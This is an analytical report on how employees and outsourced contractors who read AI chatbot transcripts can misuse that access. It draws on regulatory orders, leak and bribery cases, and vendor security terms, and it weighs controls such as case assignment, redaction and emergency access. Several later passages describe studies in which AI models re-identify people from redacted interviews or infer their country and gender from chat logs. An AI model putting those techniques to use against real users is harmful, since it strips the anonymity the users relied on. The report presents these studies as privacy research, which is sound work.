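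The FTC's October 2018 *Decision and Order* bars Uber from misrepresenting how far it monitors or audits employees' access to personal information. Uber must also run a privacy programme that covers foreseeable risks, including those from its own staff, and have an outside expert assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Uber neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order included no fine, but Uber could face civil penalties for breaking it.

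That order does not specifically require Uber to log each lookup or to check the logs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, had asked for an automated system to report improper access by employees. The FTC declined, explaining in its reply, published in *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc* (2018), that it had drafted the order to address Uber's deceptive statements, not to impose obligations that might be unrelated to them. It thought the general privacy programme would cover many of the group's concerns. This is a reasonable legal argument, but the order left Uber to decide how closely to watch its own staff, subject to the outside assessor's view.

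Five years later the FTC accused Ring of unfair practices as well as deception, and the terms were much more specific. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) allows employees and contractors to review private recordings only in five situations:

- the law or a legal process requires it;
- Ring is investigating suspected or actual illegal activity;
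- Ring needs to establish, exercise or defend its legal rights;
- review is necessary or appropriate to prevent physical or other harm or financial loss;
- the user has given clear and specific consent, for which accepting the terms of service is not enough.

Reviewers must attest that they will watch a recording only for the specified purpose, and Ring must train them. Ring must also limit each person's access to what their job requires and check at least once a year that they still need it. It must log and monitor access, including every viewing of a recording, except for staff who can access only encrypted recordings and cannot decrypt them.

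Ring also had to pay $5.8 million and delete the recordings that staff had reviewed and annotated for research before March 2018. It had to delete any models or algorithms built from that work too, unless deletion was technically infeasible. For a company that trains chatbots on conversations its staff have rated, a similar term could cost far more than the fine. But the company might be able to use the exception by arguing that it can't remove the effect of particular chats without training the model again.

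Outside assessors must examine Ring's programme every two years for 20 years. They may not rely mainly on what Ring's managers tell them, and they must describe the evidence they tested and the hours they worked. These rules partly address an objection that the World Privacy Forum, another campaign group, had raised to the Uber order. The group argued that an "assessment" measures a company against a standard the company sets for itself, whereas an audit uses criteria fixed in advance.

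An AI company under the same rules could still open many flagged conversations without asking the user, such as a threat against a former business partner, to prevent physical harm, or a suspected fraud, to investigate illegal activity. It would need the user's specific consent to use ordinary chats to improve the model, which is stricter than the practice at companies that review chats for this purpose unless the user opts out. However, the order does not require a second person to approve a viewing, and it does not stop staff from searching for a named customer, as the Ring employee did in January 2018.

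Its reporting rule probably would not cover a case like his either. Ring must tell the FTC about improper access if it discovers that 10 or more accounts were affected, or if another law requires it to notify the authorities. An employee who watches one colleague affects only one account. In the example operation, each of the five dishonest readers makes 40 improper openings a month, which could easily reach the threshold unless all 40 are of the same ex-wife's transcripts.

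### Why the cases give no rate of misuse

The number of known cases depends on how often people misuse their access and how often someone finds out. In the example operation, five of the 500 readers misuse their access. If each has a one-in-five chance of being discovered each year, the company can expect to learn of one a year. A second company with 50 dishonest readers, each with a one-in-50 chance, can also expect to learn of one, so an outsider couldn't tell from the known cases that it has ten times as many offenders.

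The FTC alleged that Ring had "no idea" how much improper access took place before February 2019, because it had no basic means of detecting it. The FTC thought it highly likely that numerous other incidents had gone unnoticed. It was making a case against Ring, so it had an interest in the worst reading, but the inference is sound, because Ring learned of every known incident from an employee and had not trained its employees to report improper access. The notice that the settlement required Ring to send its customers gives a milder impression, mentioning only the FTC's allegation that "a limited number of employees" had viewed videos without permission.

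The known offenders may also differ from those who were never caught. Barksdale boasted to his victims and Mohrer told the reporter himself. If an employee reads a husband's messages before a divorce and tells no one, the husband has no reason to complain. Known cases therefore probably overstate the share of reckless or talkative offenders and understate the share of careful ones, including those who sell what they find. They also come mostly from large American companies that attract reporters and regulators.

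Better monitoring can make a company look worse, which gives a company that fears bad publicity some reason not to monitor its staff closely. If the second company raised the chance of discovery from one in 50 to one in two, it would expect to find 25 offenders in a year instead of one, even if its staff behaved the same way.

These cases show that misuse happens, that it can last for months, and that wide access with little checking lets one person reach thousands of users, but they don't show how common misuse is among people who read chatbot transcripts. Most of the conduct took place before 2020, and AI companies may have learned from it.

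An AI company could roughly estimate how often staff open conversations improperly by testing its own checks. Suppose it asked trusted staff to secretly open 50 conversations improperly, and its checks caught 10. If the same checks had found four real cases over that period, the true number might be about 20. The estimate would be too low if real offenders hid their tracks better than the testers did, and with so few cases it could be far off. But users would learn more from it than from a statement that the company had found only four cases.

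## What is different when the readers are contractors?

An AI company's staff have often never met the contractors who read its transcripts. An outsourcing firm or an online work platform hires them, pays them and supervises most of their work. The AI company therefore depends on the firm or platform to choose honest people and notice dishonest ones. The known offenders at Google, Uber, Twitter and Ring were employees, so companies that outsource similar work are a better guide to how well this arrangement works.

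### From the AI company to the worker

There may be two companies between Meta and a person who rates its chatbot's answers: Outlier, a platform that recruits raters, and its owner, Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. OpenAI also uses outside workers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents that show people reading real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many. The agencies that supply OpenAI's trainers manage more than 10,000 contractors, according to *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026), though many of these people may never see a user's chat.

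Each extra company in the contracting chain makes it harder for the AI company to check how readers were vetted. Suppose an AI company pays a firm in Manila to review flagged chats. The firm runs short of Portuguese speakers and turns to a gig platform, which accepts a man in Recife after he takes an online language test and sends a photo of his identity card. At weekends he lets his brother use the account. The AI company wrote the rules on background checks, but only the platform could apply them to the man, and nobody has checked his brother.

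Contractors are harder to supervise because the useful information is split between the AI company and the contractor's team leader. The company may have a record of which transcripts a contractor opened, but nobody there knows him, while his team leader knows him but may see only his speed and accuracy scores. At Ring, one supervisor had both kinds of information.

Responsibility towards users is harder to pass to a contractor, at least in Europe. Constantin notes that the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must inform people. In the United States, victims may end up suing the outsourcer because the company they dealt with can push them into private arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge let students and teachers pursue claims against the outsourcer Movate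 for negligent hiring and supervision over a breach at PowerSchool, a school software company. But that breach exposed the data of nearly 50 million people, and a contracting firm may be unable to pay for harm on that scale.

Outsourcing reduces the risk that reviewers will look up people they know, as several offenders in the earlier cases did, because a reviewer in Nairobi is unlikely to know anyone in Ohio. Distance gives much less protection against bribery, since whoever pays the bribe can tell the reviewer whom to look up.

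### What contractors on Meta's AI projects saw

In August 2025, Business Insider published interviews with four people who had reviewed Meta's chatbot conversations through Outlier and a similar platform, Alignerr. They described users who talked to the chatbot as if to a friend or romantic partner and sent it selfies and explicit photos. The contractors also said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other Silicon Valley clients (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

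*AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that one contractor reviewed thousands of chats a week and saw personal information in more than half of them. The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data* reports one worker's estimate of nearly 70%. Users had typed much of this information themselves, but Meta had placed some of it alongside the chats.

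Meta replied that it has "strict policies" on access to personal data, limits what contractors see and instructs them how to handle any personal information they come across. It added that contractors on projects to personalise its AI may see certain personal information as part of their work. These statements are compatible with what the workers described, because a company can limit what contractors see and still show them a great deal of personal information.

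None of the four described misusing the data, which they saw because Meta gave it to them to read. In the example operation, a rate of one half would mean 500,000 transcripts with personal details a month, compared with 200 improper openings. That rate is one person's impression of one company's projects, so it may be much too high for other companies. Even at a tenth of it, assigned work would expose far more people than snooping does. Redacting transcripts or not attaching users' profiles to their chats would reduce this exposure, but better discipline among the readers would not.

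### Voice assistants, robot vacuums and smart glasses

Smith summarises similar reports from 2019 about voice assistants. The *Guardian* found that Apple's contractors regularly heard highly sensitive recordings from Siri users, while Apple had no specific procedures for handling them. Amazon had thousands of people around the world listening to and transcribing clips from Alexa. Microsoft's contractors often heard children whose Xbox consoles had started recording by accident. Facebook paid contractors to transcribe audio chats without telling them where the audio came from, then paused the work.

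These reports mostly concern exposure through assigned work, and often the users didn't know they were being recorded. In July 2019, however, a contractor who reviewed Dutch recordings for Google gave more than a thousand of them to the Belgian broadcaster VRT. The contractor may have wanted to warn the public, but the recordings had still left Google's control.

In December 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported on a more ordinary leak, of images recorded by Roomba vacuum cleaners. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, had put development models with cameras in the homes of employees and paid testers, who had agreed to the recording. It sent footage to Scale AI, whose gig workers labelled the objects in it. In 2020 workers in Venezuela posted screenshots in closed online groups, including one of a woman sitting on a toilet. Gig workers use such groups to discuss their tasks, so some may have wanted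 help with labelling. iRobot said it would end its relationship with the provider that leaked the images.

Workers who reviewed footage from Meta's smart glasses saw equally intimate material. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* published an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 employees of Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. According to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*, the employees described clips that showed bank cards and people undressing, having sex and using the bathroom. Former Meta employees said software blurred faces automatically, but one admitted that it sometimes missed them in difficult light.

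The workers told journalists what they had seen, but the reports don't describe anyone taking footage out of the building. Sama had cameras in its office and didn't allow recording devices there, which may partly explain the difference from the Roomba case.

Meta has since ended its contract with Sama, saying the firm did not meet its standards (The Next Web, *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*). On 16 April 2026 Sama announced that 1,108 people would lose their jobs. Meta also faces a US lawsuit over the glasses, and on 31 August the plaintiffs widened the suit to cover bystanders. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, quotes Meta as saying that it will fight the allegations and that it takes steps to filter out identifying information. Bystanders in such footage, like people whom someone else discusses with a chatbot, did not agree to any terms of service.

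### The Coinbase bribes

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) lists the data the agents copied, including names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories. The criminals couldn't get into accounts with this data, but they could call a customer, pose as Coinbase staff, mention a recent transaction and persuade the customer to transfer money. The theft affected more than 69,000 customers. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and estimated its likely costs at $180 million to $400 million.

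Some of the agents worked for TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing firm, at its centre in Indore, India. Five former employees told Reuters that TaskUs had caught a woman photographing her work screen with her own phone (Claims Journal, *Sources Say Coinbase Breach Linked to Customer Data Leak in India*, 2025). A group of customers later alleged in court that the criminals paid $200 a picture, that the woman took as many as 200 pictures on some days, and that team leaders and operations managers took part (Weiss, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, 2025). TaskUs says it found only two employees who stole data and calls the allegations "entirely without merit".

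The workers earned $500 to $700 a month, according to a source in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025). If the alleged price of $200 a photograph is right, three or four photographs brought in a month's wages, and 200 brought in $40,000, or roughly five to seven years' wages. Few chatbot transcripts would sell for that much, because most wouldn't help a thief find money to steal. But a reader who could find conversations in which users asked about moving a large inheritance would have something similar to sell.

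Coinbase said it had known in earlier months of contractors opening data "without business need", but recognised a wider campaign only when the ransom demand arrived on 11 May. The criminals had approached several outsourcing firms, so an incident at any one of them could look like the work of a single dishonest employee. An AI company that uses several vendors for reviewing would have to compare their incident reports itself, since no vendor sees the others'.

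The allegation that managers took part remains unproven, but if it is true, the case also raises a problem for any safeguard that relies on a supervisor. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive said that Indian police had arrested a former support agent (Bloomberg Law, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025).

### In the office and at home

Offices that moderate social media have spent years trying to stop people from copying what is on the screen. In February 2019, Casey Newton described in *The Verge* a site in Phoenix, Arizona, that the outsourcing firm Cognizant ran for Facebook. Moderators had to leave their phones in lockers. They could not have pens or paper at their desks, not even a scrap as small as a gum wrapper, in case someone wrote down a user's details. They kept small items such as hand lotion in clear plastic bags so that managers could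 see them.

Other common controls on the worker's computer include blocking printing, USB sticks and most websites, and using software to record the screen or measure how long each item takes. Workers also sign confidentiality agreements, which deter some leaks but can discourage people from reporting wrongdoing.

A phone ban limits how much information a reader can take, though it can't stop them from memorising some. Someone without a phone or a pen might memorise a few names and addresses a day. That is enough to betray a dissident, but would be of little use to a gang that wanted the records of thousands of bank customers.

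The ban works only if someone enforces it every day. In their lawsuit, as described in Sephton's *8 Shocking Claims from Coinbase Data Breach Lawsuit*, the customers allege that TaskUs had a ban but largely failed to enforce its data protection rules. They also allege that the woman in Indore had been at work since September 2024 and that TaskUs found the phone at her desk on 1 January 2025.

Contractors who work from home have no locker where they must leave their phones and no supervisor walking past. The employer can still manage the laptop, block copying and record which transcripts the worker opens, but it can't see a phone held up to the screen or a flatmate reading over the worker's shoulder. When Facebook sent its moderators home in March 2020, it said that some of the work could not be done there for safety, privacy and legal reasons. Gig platforms have less choice because they rely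 on home working to recruit people quickly in dozens of languages.

An employer could use cameras to monitor contractors who work at home. NBC News reported in August 2021 that Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, had pressed workers in Colombia to accept contracts that allowed video monitoring of their home workspaces and covered data about family members, including children. Such a camera might catch someone photographing a screen, but it would also create a second store of private recordings that someone else would have to watch. For the most sensitive transcripts, it seems better to keep the work in an office and accept slower recruitment.

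### Do low pay, distress and turnover raise the risk?

Sergio Garcia, who runs a crypto investigations company, told Weiss and Roberts that low-paid support agents were "the weakest point in the chain" because they had an economic reason to take a bribe. This is plausible, but low pay can't be the whole explanation, since Ahmad Abouammo had a professional job at Twitter when he allegedly took Saudi money. Even a large pay rise would not have made the alleged Coinbase bribes unattractive. The plaintiffs say a comparable American support worker earns about $43,000 a year, hardly more than the woman in Indore could allegedly make in one day. Higher pay raises the price of a bribe and gives people more to lose, so it should deter small bribes better than large ones.

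Research on insiders is similarly mixed. *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (2004), by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, examined 23 incidents in banks and other financial firms. About four in five of the offenders wanted money, but only around a quarter were known to be in financial difficulty. In a 2005 companion study of 49 cases of computer sabotage, most offenders had a grievance about work and wanted revenge. So grievance may be a better warning of sabotage than of data theft. Neither study compared the offenders with people who had the same grievances or debts and did nothing, so we can't tell how much either one raises the risk.

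The psychologist Jerald Greenberg came closer to a test in 1990. A manufacturer cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one, managers explained the reasons fully and apologetically, and at the other they said very little. Theft rose at both plants, but considerably more at the second, and fell again when normal pay returned. The workers stole goods, not data, and the study covered only a few plants, but the result suggests that feeling cheated matters as well as being poor. This is relevant to Outlier because *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) covers a report that accuses the platform of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work and then underpaying them.

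The evidence that moderation harms moderators is much stronger than the evidence that this harm leads them to misuse data. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya with post-traumatic stress disorder. They were suing Meta and Samasource Kenya, Sama's local company, so they weren't a random sample. Distress could make a reader careless, or desperate to talk to someone about what they had read, but it seems less likely to make them sell customer records. An AI company has good reason to reduce that distress anyway, because it is responsible for giving people the work.

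Turnover increases the number of people who have had access. If a fifth of the 500 readers in the example operation leave each year and the company replaces them, 800 people will have read transcripts within three years. If four-fifths leave each year, the total is 1,700. If one recruit in 100 is dishonest, as in the example, the team will have about five dishonest readers at any time in either case. But over the three years, the higher turnover will have given 17 dishonest people access instead of eight, and more of them will have left before anyone noticed a pattern. New readers also make more innocent mistakes. Outsiders rarely learn the true turnover. In January 2024, a US court let investors pursue a claim that TaskUs had misled them by describing its turnover as low, according to *Lozada v. TaskUs, Inc. et al*, a page published by the investors' law firm, Bleichmar Fonti & Auld.

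Watching contractors more closely can create the grievances it is meant to contain. In *Stripped of Agency* (2022), Thiel and colleagues gave about 200 American workers a task on which they could cheat and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. The monitored group cheated more. The researchers attributed this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they feel watched, though fair treatment weakened the effect.

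A larger study in real workplaces points the other way. Pierce, Snow and McAfee's *Cleaning House* (2015) followed 392 American restaurants that installed software to alert managers to suspicious transactions. Theft by waiting staff fell by about 22%, and sales rose. That software targeted a specific offence, whereas TikTok moderators allege in *Young et al v. ByteDance Inc. et al* that the system monitoring them immediately flagged anyone who stopped for a couple of minutes after a particularly graphic video. Recording which transcripts a reader opens is much closer to the restaurant software. Timing a reader's recovery from a violent video doesn't protect any user's privacy and is likely to anger honest staff.

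Biometric checks are harder to classify. They are one of the few ways to find out whether a contractor has lent their account to a relative, but workers may also have grounds to object to them. On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale AI over its treatment of Outlier workers, and *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) lists invasive biometric verification among the allegations.

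Fear also keeps the people most likely to notice misuse from reporting it. A colleague exposed the Ring engineer in 2017. At Sama, one worker said of the private footage, "If you start asking questions, you are gone." TaskUs laid off 226 people in Indore after the discovery, although it said only two had stolen data. A reader who suspects a colleague and knows the whole team could lose their jobs has a strong reason to say nothing.

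### What OpenAI requires of its subcontractors

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), dated 26 June, are its strictest published terms for outside firms. They are stricter in several places than its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), the general terms for companies that sell it goods or services.

| Subject | General supplier terms, June 2025 | Professional services terms, June 2026 |
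|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Supplier keeps a current list | OpenAI receives a staffing plan 15 days before work starts and changes within 24 hours |
| Identity | Supplier verifies it | Supplier verifies it to the highest US government standard or an approved equivalent |
| Work for rival AI labs | No rule | No similar work at the same time without OpenAI's written approval |
| Personal computers | No explicit ban | Banned unless OpenAI approves in writing |
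| Passing work to another firm | Supplier assesses the firm | OpenAI must approve any firm that gets access |
| Desks and screens | No rule | Clean desks and clear screens |
| Security incidents | Notice within 48 hours | Notice within 24 hours |

The 2026 terms would address much of the trouble in the Recife example. OpenAI would have to approve the gig platform, the man's name would have to appear on the staffing plan, and he would need a laptop managed by his employer. The supplier would also have to check the past seven years of criminal records where the law allows, review everyone's access at least quarterly, and notify OpenAI within two hours when someone with access to OpenAI's systems leaves.

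The terms would do less about the Coinbase method. They forbid personal storage of confidential data, which covers a photograph on a phone, but they don't require the supplier to keep phones out of the room. They require video surveillance only "where appropriate", whereas the 2025 terms require it around the clock. Both documents require suppliers to link "privileged" actions, such as an administrator's changes, to a named person, but opening an assigned transcript probably doesn't count as privileged. The supplier must keep enough audit records for an investigation, but the terms don't specifically require a record of every transcript opened, whereas Ring's settlement requires such a record for videos.

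The supplier must have rules for home working, but it must also restrict entry, keep visitor logs and escort visitors wherever people access confidential data. Read literally, those access requirements would apply in a contractor's home, where they would be awkward to follow.

The 2026 terms probably do not apply to most people who read ChatGPT transcripts. They define a customer as the OpenAI customer that "receives or benefits from" the services, and much of the text concerns work inside customers' own systems. This fits a consultant who installs OpenAI's products at a bank. The definition of confidential data is broad enough to include a ChatGPT user's chats, and OpenAI could write the terms into a review firm's contract. But the firm would then have to keep those chats for seven years, unless the contract or a data handling plan set another period. That makes little sense for conversations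 that OpenAI normally deletes within 30 days of a user's request.

The general 2025 terms are more likely to apply. They cover any information a supplier receives from OpenAI, and OpenAI's data-processing agreement for suppliers makes them the minimum standard. If they apply, the firms whose workers read users' chats may have twice as long to report a leak as the consultants do and face no explicit ban on personal computers. Individual contracts could be stricter, but OpenAI doesn't publish them.

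OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026), updated on 15 October, is the one document that names this work. It covers "prompt or response review", content moderation and trust-and-safety review, and deals mainly with how suppliers treat the people who do this work. Suppliers must warn recruits about distressing material, offer breaks and mental health support, and let workers decline psychologically unsafe tasks without losing pay they are legally owed. Monitoring must be lawful, disclosed and proportionate. Workers, including those on gig platforms, must be able to report concerns directly to OpenAI, and suppliers may not retaliate. Direct reporting could help in a case like the one alleged at TaskUs, where a worker's own managers might be taking bribes.

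## How can a reader's access be narrowed?

Least privilege, the rule that staff get only the access their job requires, is easy to apply to people who don't work with users' data, because the company can deny them access entirely. It is harder to apply to transcript readers, whose job is to read users' conversations. The rule restricts them very little until the company decides what access each task requires and builds those limits into the review tool.

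### Designing the review tool

A user asked where his former business partner parks his car, and the conversation was flagged. The company first has to decide who may log in to the tool that displays it. It could admit everyone who works with user data, or only reviewers it has trained to assess threats.

The company then decides how those reviewers reach the conversation. They might search for it by name, email address or keyword, or receive it from a queue without choosing it.

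The tool can open only the flagged message, the messages around it as well, the whole conversation, or everything the user has written. It can show names or replace them with labels such as "Person 1". Access can end when the reviewer closes the case, or last as long as they have the job. The tool can let the reviewer copy, print and download the text, or only display it.

A bad choice at one step can undo a good one at another. If a reader can find a conversation by searching for her husband's email address, masking his name in the text won't hide from her who wrote it. If she can download the conversation, she can keep a copy after her access ends.

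### Access by role, by case and by purpose

Suppose one of the 500 reviewers in the example operation is the business partner's sister. Role-based access gives everyone with the same job the same permissions. She reviews threats, so she can open the conversation even though a colleague is handling it. She reads about the user's debts and tells her brother, who is about to sue the user. Role-based access takes little work to run, because the company only has to define a few roles and update people's roles when they change jobs. But it gives the sister the same access as the colleague who needs to read the conversation.

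Under case-based access, software assigns the conversation to one reviewer, opens it only for that person and closes it once they have decided. The sister can't read it unless the software happens to assign it to her. If the user appeals, the software opens the conversation for a second reviewer.

Purpose-based access requires readers to state why they want the conversation, and the software then opens only what that purpose allows. A reviewer assessing the threat sees the messages but not the user's payment details. An engineer investigating why a reply broke off sees the error record and the last exchange, but not the debts. A rater sees nothing if the user has opted out of training. This also helps control later use, since text opened to assess a threat shouldn't end up in a training set. But the sister can type "threat assessment" as easily as her colleague can. A stated purpose restrains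 her only if the software checks it against something she doesn't control, such as an open case assigned to her.

A company can restrict access by role, case and purpose together. It uses the role to decide who is eligible, the case to decide which eligible reader gets the conversation, and the purpose to limit what that reader sees.

### Case assignment in the example operation

In the example operation, the five dishonest readers improperly open transcripts 200 times a month. If the company removes the search box and lets readers open only the transcripts assigned to them, that number falls to zero, provided they have no other way to access transcripts.

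A reader could still wait for a particular person to turn up in the queue, but would usually wait a very long time. The classifier flags about one conversation in 1,000, and each flagged conversation has a one-in-500 chance of going to a given reader. If a reader's ex-husband has 20 conversations in a month, her chance of receiving any of them is about one in 25,000. The chance is higher if he writes about things that often trigger the classifier.

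Case assignment doesn't stop those five readers from misusing the 10,000 transcripts a month that the software assigns to them. It therefore works well against someone who wants a particular person's chats, such as a jealous ex-wife, but badly against a thief who will sell any transcript they are assigned.

Random assignment also works less well in small groups. If only three reviewers read Welsh, each has a one-in-three chance of receiving any flagged Welsh conversation, and is more likely to know the person who wrote it. The company could send some of these cases to a reviewer elsewhere who uses translation software, but that reviewer might miss a joke or a local expression.

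Readers need a way to return cases where they have a conflict of interest, such as a conversation involving a brother's enemy. But if they can return as many as they like, they can skim hundreds of conversations and keep the interesting ones. The review tool could limit returns and show only the language and type of case until the reader accepts it. It should also pick the next reader at random, so that two dishonest colleagues can't pass cases to each other.

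### How much of the conversation to open

A reviewer who sees only the message "Where does he usually park?" can easily make the wrong decision. She might dismiss the question as harmless, even though the user wrote half an hour earlier that he wanted to hurt the man. Or she might ban the user, even though earlier messages explain that the car belongs to a bankrupt business whose liquidator has asked for it back.

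A reviewer who sees only the last message would probably miss important context in many conversations. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) examined how users' requests develop over several messages and found that roughly half of the elements that defined a request appeared only in earlier turns. The study looked at ordinary requests rather than threats, but a reviewer would face the same difficulty.

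One compromise is to show the reader the flagged exchange and a few messages on either side, then let them open more in steps, giving a reason each time. If half of each reader's 100 daily cases need one more step and each step takes 20 seconds, a team of 500 loses about 139 hours a day, or the work of 17 readers. The first view should include enough context for readers to decide most cases without opening more.

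### How well does software remove personal details?

Researchers usually measure redaction software by its recall, the share of personal details it finds. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) collects results for clinical notes, where recall ranged from 86% to 99.6%. The paper treats about 95% as the practical benchmark.

Even 95% recall would leave personal details in many transcripts. If half of the million monthly transcripts in the example operation contained four personal details each, and the software's misses were independent, about 19% of that half, or 93,000 transcripts, would still show at least one detail. At 80% recall, the number would be about 295,000. In practice, misses tend to cluster, because software that fails to recognise an unusual name may miss it every time. Fewer transcripts would then be affected, but some would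 show much more.

Realistically, a redaction model will find about 80% of the personal data in unfamiliar text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's redaction model found 98% of the personal data in a large synthetic benchmark, but only 79.5% in a set of invented legal and medical questions. Only 41% of the text it masked in those questions counted as personal data, partly because the test's builders had labelled only details about the person asking. Further training on a tenth of that dataset's training examples raised both the 79.5% and the 41% to about 96%. An AI company could probably make a similar gain on its own chats, but a person or another model would first have to read and label unredacted chats.

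In short English test sentences, OpenAI's model found nearly all names but only 41% of addresses, even when a phrase just before the address identified it as one. When people wrote digits as words, the model found 67% of the personal data. The missed addresses are worrying in stalking cases, where an address may be the most dangerous detail on the screen.

Detectors of personal identifiers can also work less well in some languages. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) compares four detectors on benchmark text, after adjusting each to raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of identifier. The paper's own detector, the best in most comparisons, found 97% to 100% of card, social security and tax numbers in six European languages, but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. It covers 12 types of identifier but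 not people's names, so a company that used it to protect users from readers would need a second tool for names.

De Bourcy and colleagues warn that too much redaction can remove context a reviewer needs. If the tool hides every place name in the angry user's chat, the reviewer can't tell whether he is asking about the car park behind his old shop or the street where the partner's children live. The tool could let the reviewer unmask one detail at a time, and it could record each detail she unmasks.

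### When the story identifies the person

Suppose the failed business was the only bowling alley in a small Scottish town. Even if software removes both men's names and the town's, a reader from the area will still know who the men are.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how often an AI model could make the same connection. They generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, removed the names, and asked models to work out who each person was. They then ran standard masking software on 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 model set-ups had succeeded. After masking, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of them, and the average success rate fell only from 75% to 62%.

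The masking changed less than half a percent of the characters, because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases. A job, a project and a rough date can together identify someone who isn't named. Replacing true facts with plausible false ones worked better, reducing the average success rate to 34%. But a reviewer can't judge a threat from a conversation full of invented facts.

These figures are too high for a typical chatbot user. The researchers chose people with a public presence online, and the masking test included only interviews that a model had already solved. A lower estimate comes from 1,250 real interviews about people's work, which Anthropic published with some details removed. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found verifiable evidence of who was speaking in 53 of them, about 4%, although some of it pointed to a small group, such as a paper's authors.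 Wen and Li verified 43. At those rates, roughly 34,000 to 42,000 transcripts a month would be identifiable in the example operation. People describe their work in unusual detail in such interviews, so the rate for flagged chats could be quite different.

Identifying people from redacted transcripts takes little skill. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) matched six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, for less than 50 cents and in about four minutes per transcript. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

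A reader can do harm without knowing a user's name. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that a model could infer users' country of residence and gender from chat logs even after names and everything users had said about their own demographics were removed. The model scored 0.86 out of 1 for country and 0.76 for gender. A reader working for a foreign government could use such inferences to pick out likely exiles from an assigned queue, then look more closely at their conversations.

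Redaction still helps against curious readers. A reader with five minutes per case is less likely to recognise a neighbour if the neighbour's name isn't on the screen. But redaction should supplement case assignment, because a company that relies on redaction alone may feel safe giving the text to far more people.

### View-only tools and photographs

A view-only tool displays text but blocks copying, printing and downloading. It prevents careless pasting and makes large thefts slower.

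Copy-blocking can't stop a reader from photographing the screen with a phone. At TaskUs, a worker allegedly did this up to 200 times a day. If each transcript fills five screens, a reader who opens 2,000 transcripts a month would need 50 days at that rate to photograph them all. With a download button, they could take them all in minutes. Copy-blocking is therefore useful against bulk theft, but not against the theft of a single conversation.

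Some tools display the reader's ID faintly across the screen, so that a leaked picture shows whose screen it came from. This may deter someone who plans to send a picture to a newspaper or post it in a group chat. It does little to deter someone selling to a private buyer, who has no reason to show the company the picture. A reader can also avoid leaking the ID by writing down the important facts instead of taking a picture.

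### Emergency access

Narrow access sometimes delays urgent work. Suppose a user writes that he is driving to his former partner's house with a gun, and the assigned reviewer has gone home. Emergency access lets another reader open the conversation at once. The reader has to enter a reason, and the tool alerts a manager and closes the access after, say, an hour. Someone then checks what the reader opened and whether the reason was true.

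Without that examination, readers tend to use emergency access routinely, because it is quicker than waiting for the right permission and they soon learn that nobody questions "urgent" as a reason. Emergency access also attracts dishonest readers because it usually has to include a search by name or account, which the company may have removed from the ordinary tool.

Hospitals have had this problem with patients' records. In 2006 Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system that let staff override the normal limits. They found that staff used the override too often for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and the reasons staff gave were so uninformative, that checking it for misuse was not feasible.

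In the example operation, if each reader used emergency access once a month, there would be 500 uses to check. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take 125 hours a month, which one full-time employee could manage. If each reader used it once a day, there would be 10,000 uses a month, and checking them would take about 16 people. The five dishonest readers' 200 improper openings would be much harder to find among 10,000 uses than among 500. Frequent use can also mean that the ordinary limits are too tight, in which case the company should loosen them for the tasks that keep requiring emergency access.

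### Anthropic's rules of June 2026

The rules Anthropic introduced on 9 June 2026 for its most capable models are an unusually detailed public example of narrowed access. They applied to business customers who had previously had zero data retention. Anthropic said the policy did not affect consumer plans, so Claude users on those plans did not get these protections.

Anthropic has published two versions of the rules, the stricter one first. On the day the policy took effect, lebovic shared a copy of the help page with the stricter version in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, and that version was still there on 10 June. By 26 July Anthropic had replaced it with a looser one, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

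| Subject | Wording of 9 June | Wording in place by 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read | Only after a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Only through a "controlled access path"; a flag for potential harm is one example |
| Who may read | A small set of approved reviewers | The same |
| Copying | Tooling prevents export, copying and downloading | No promise |
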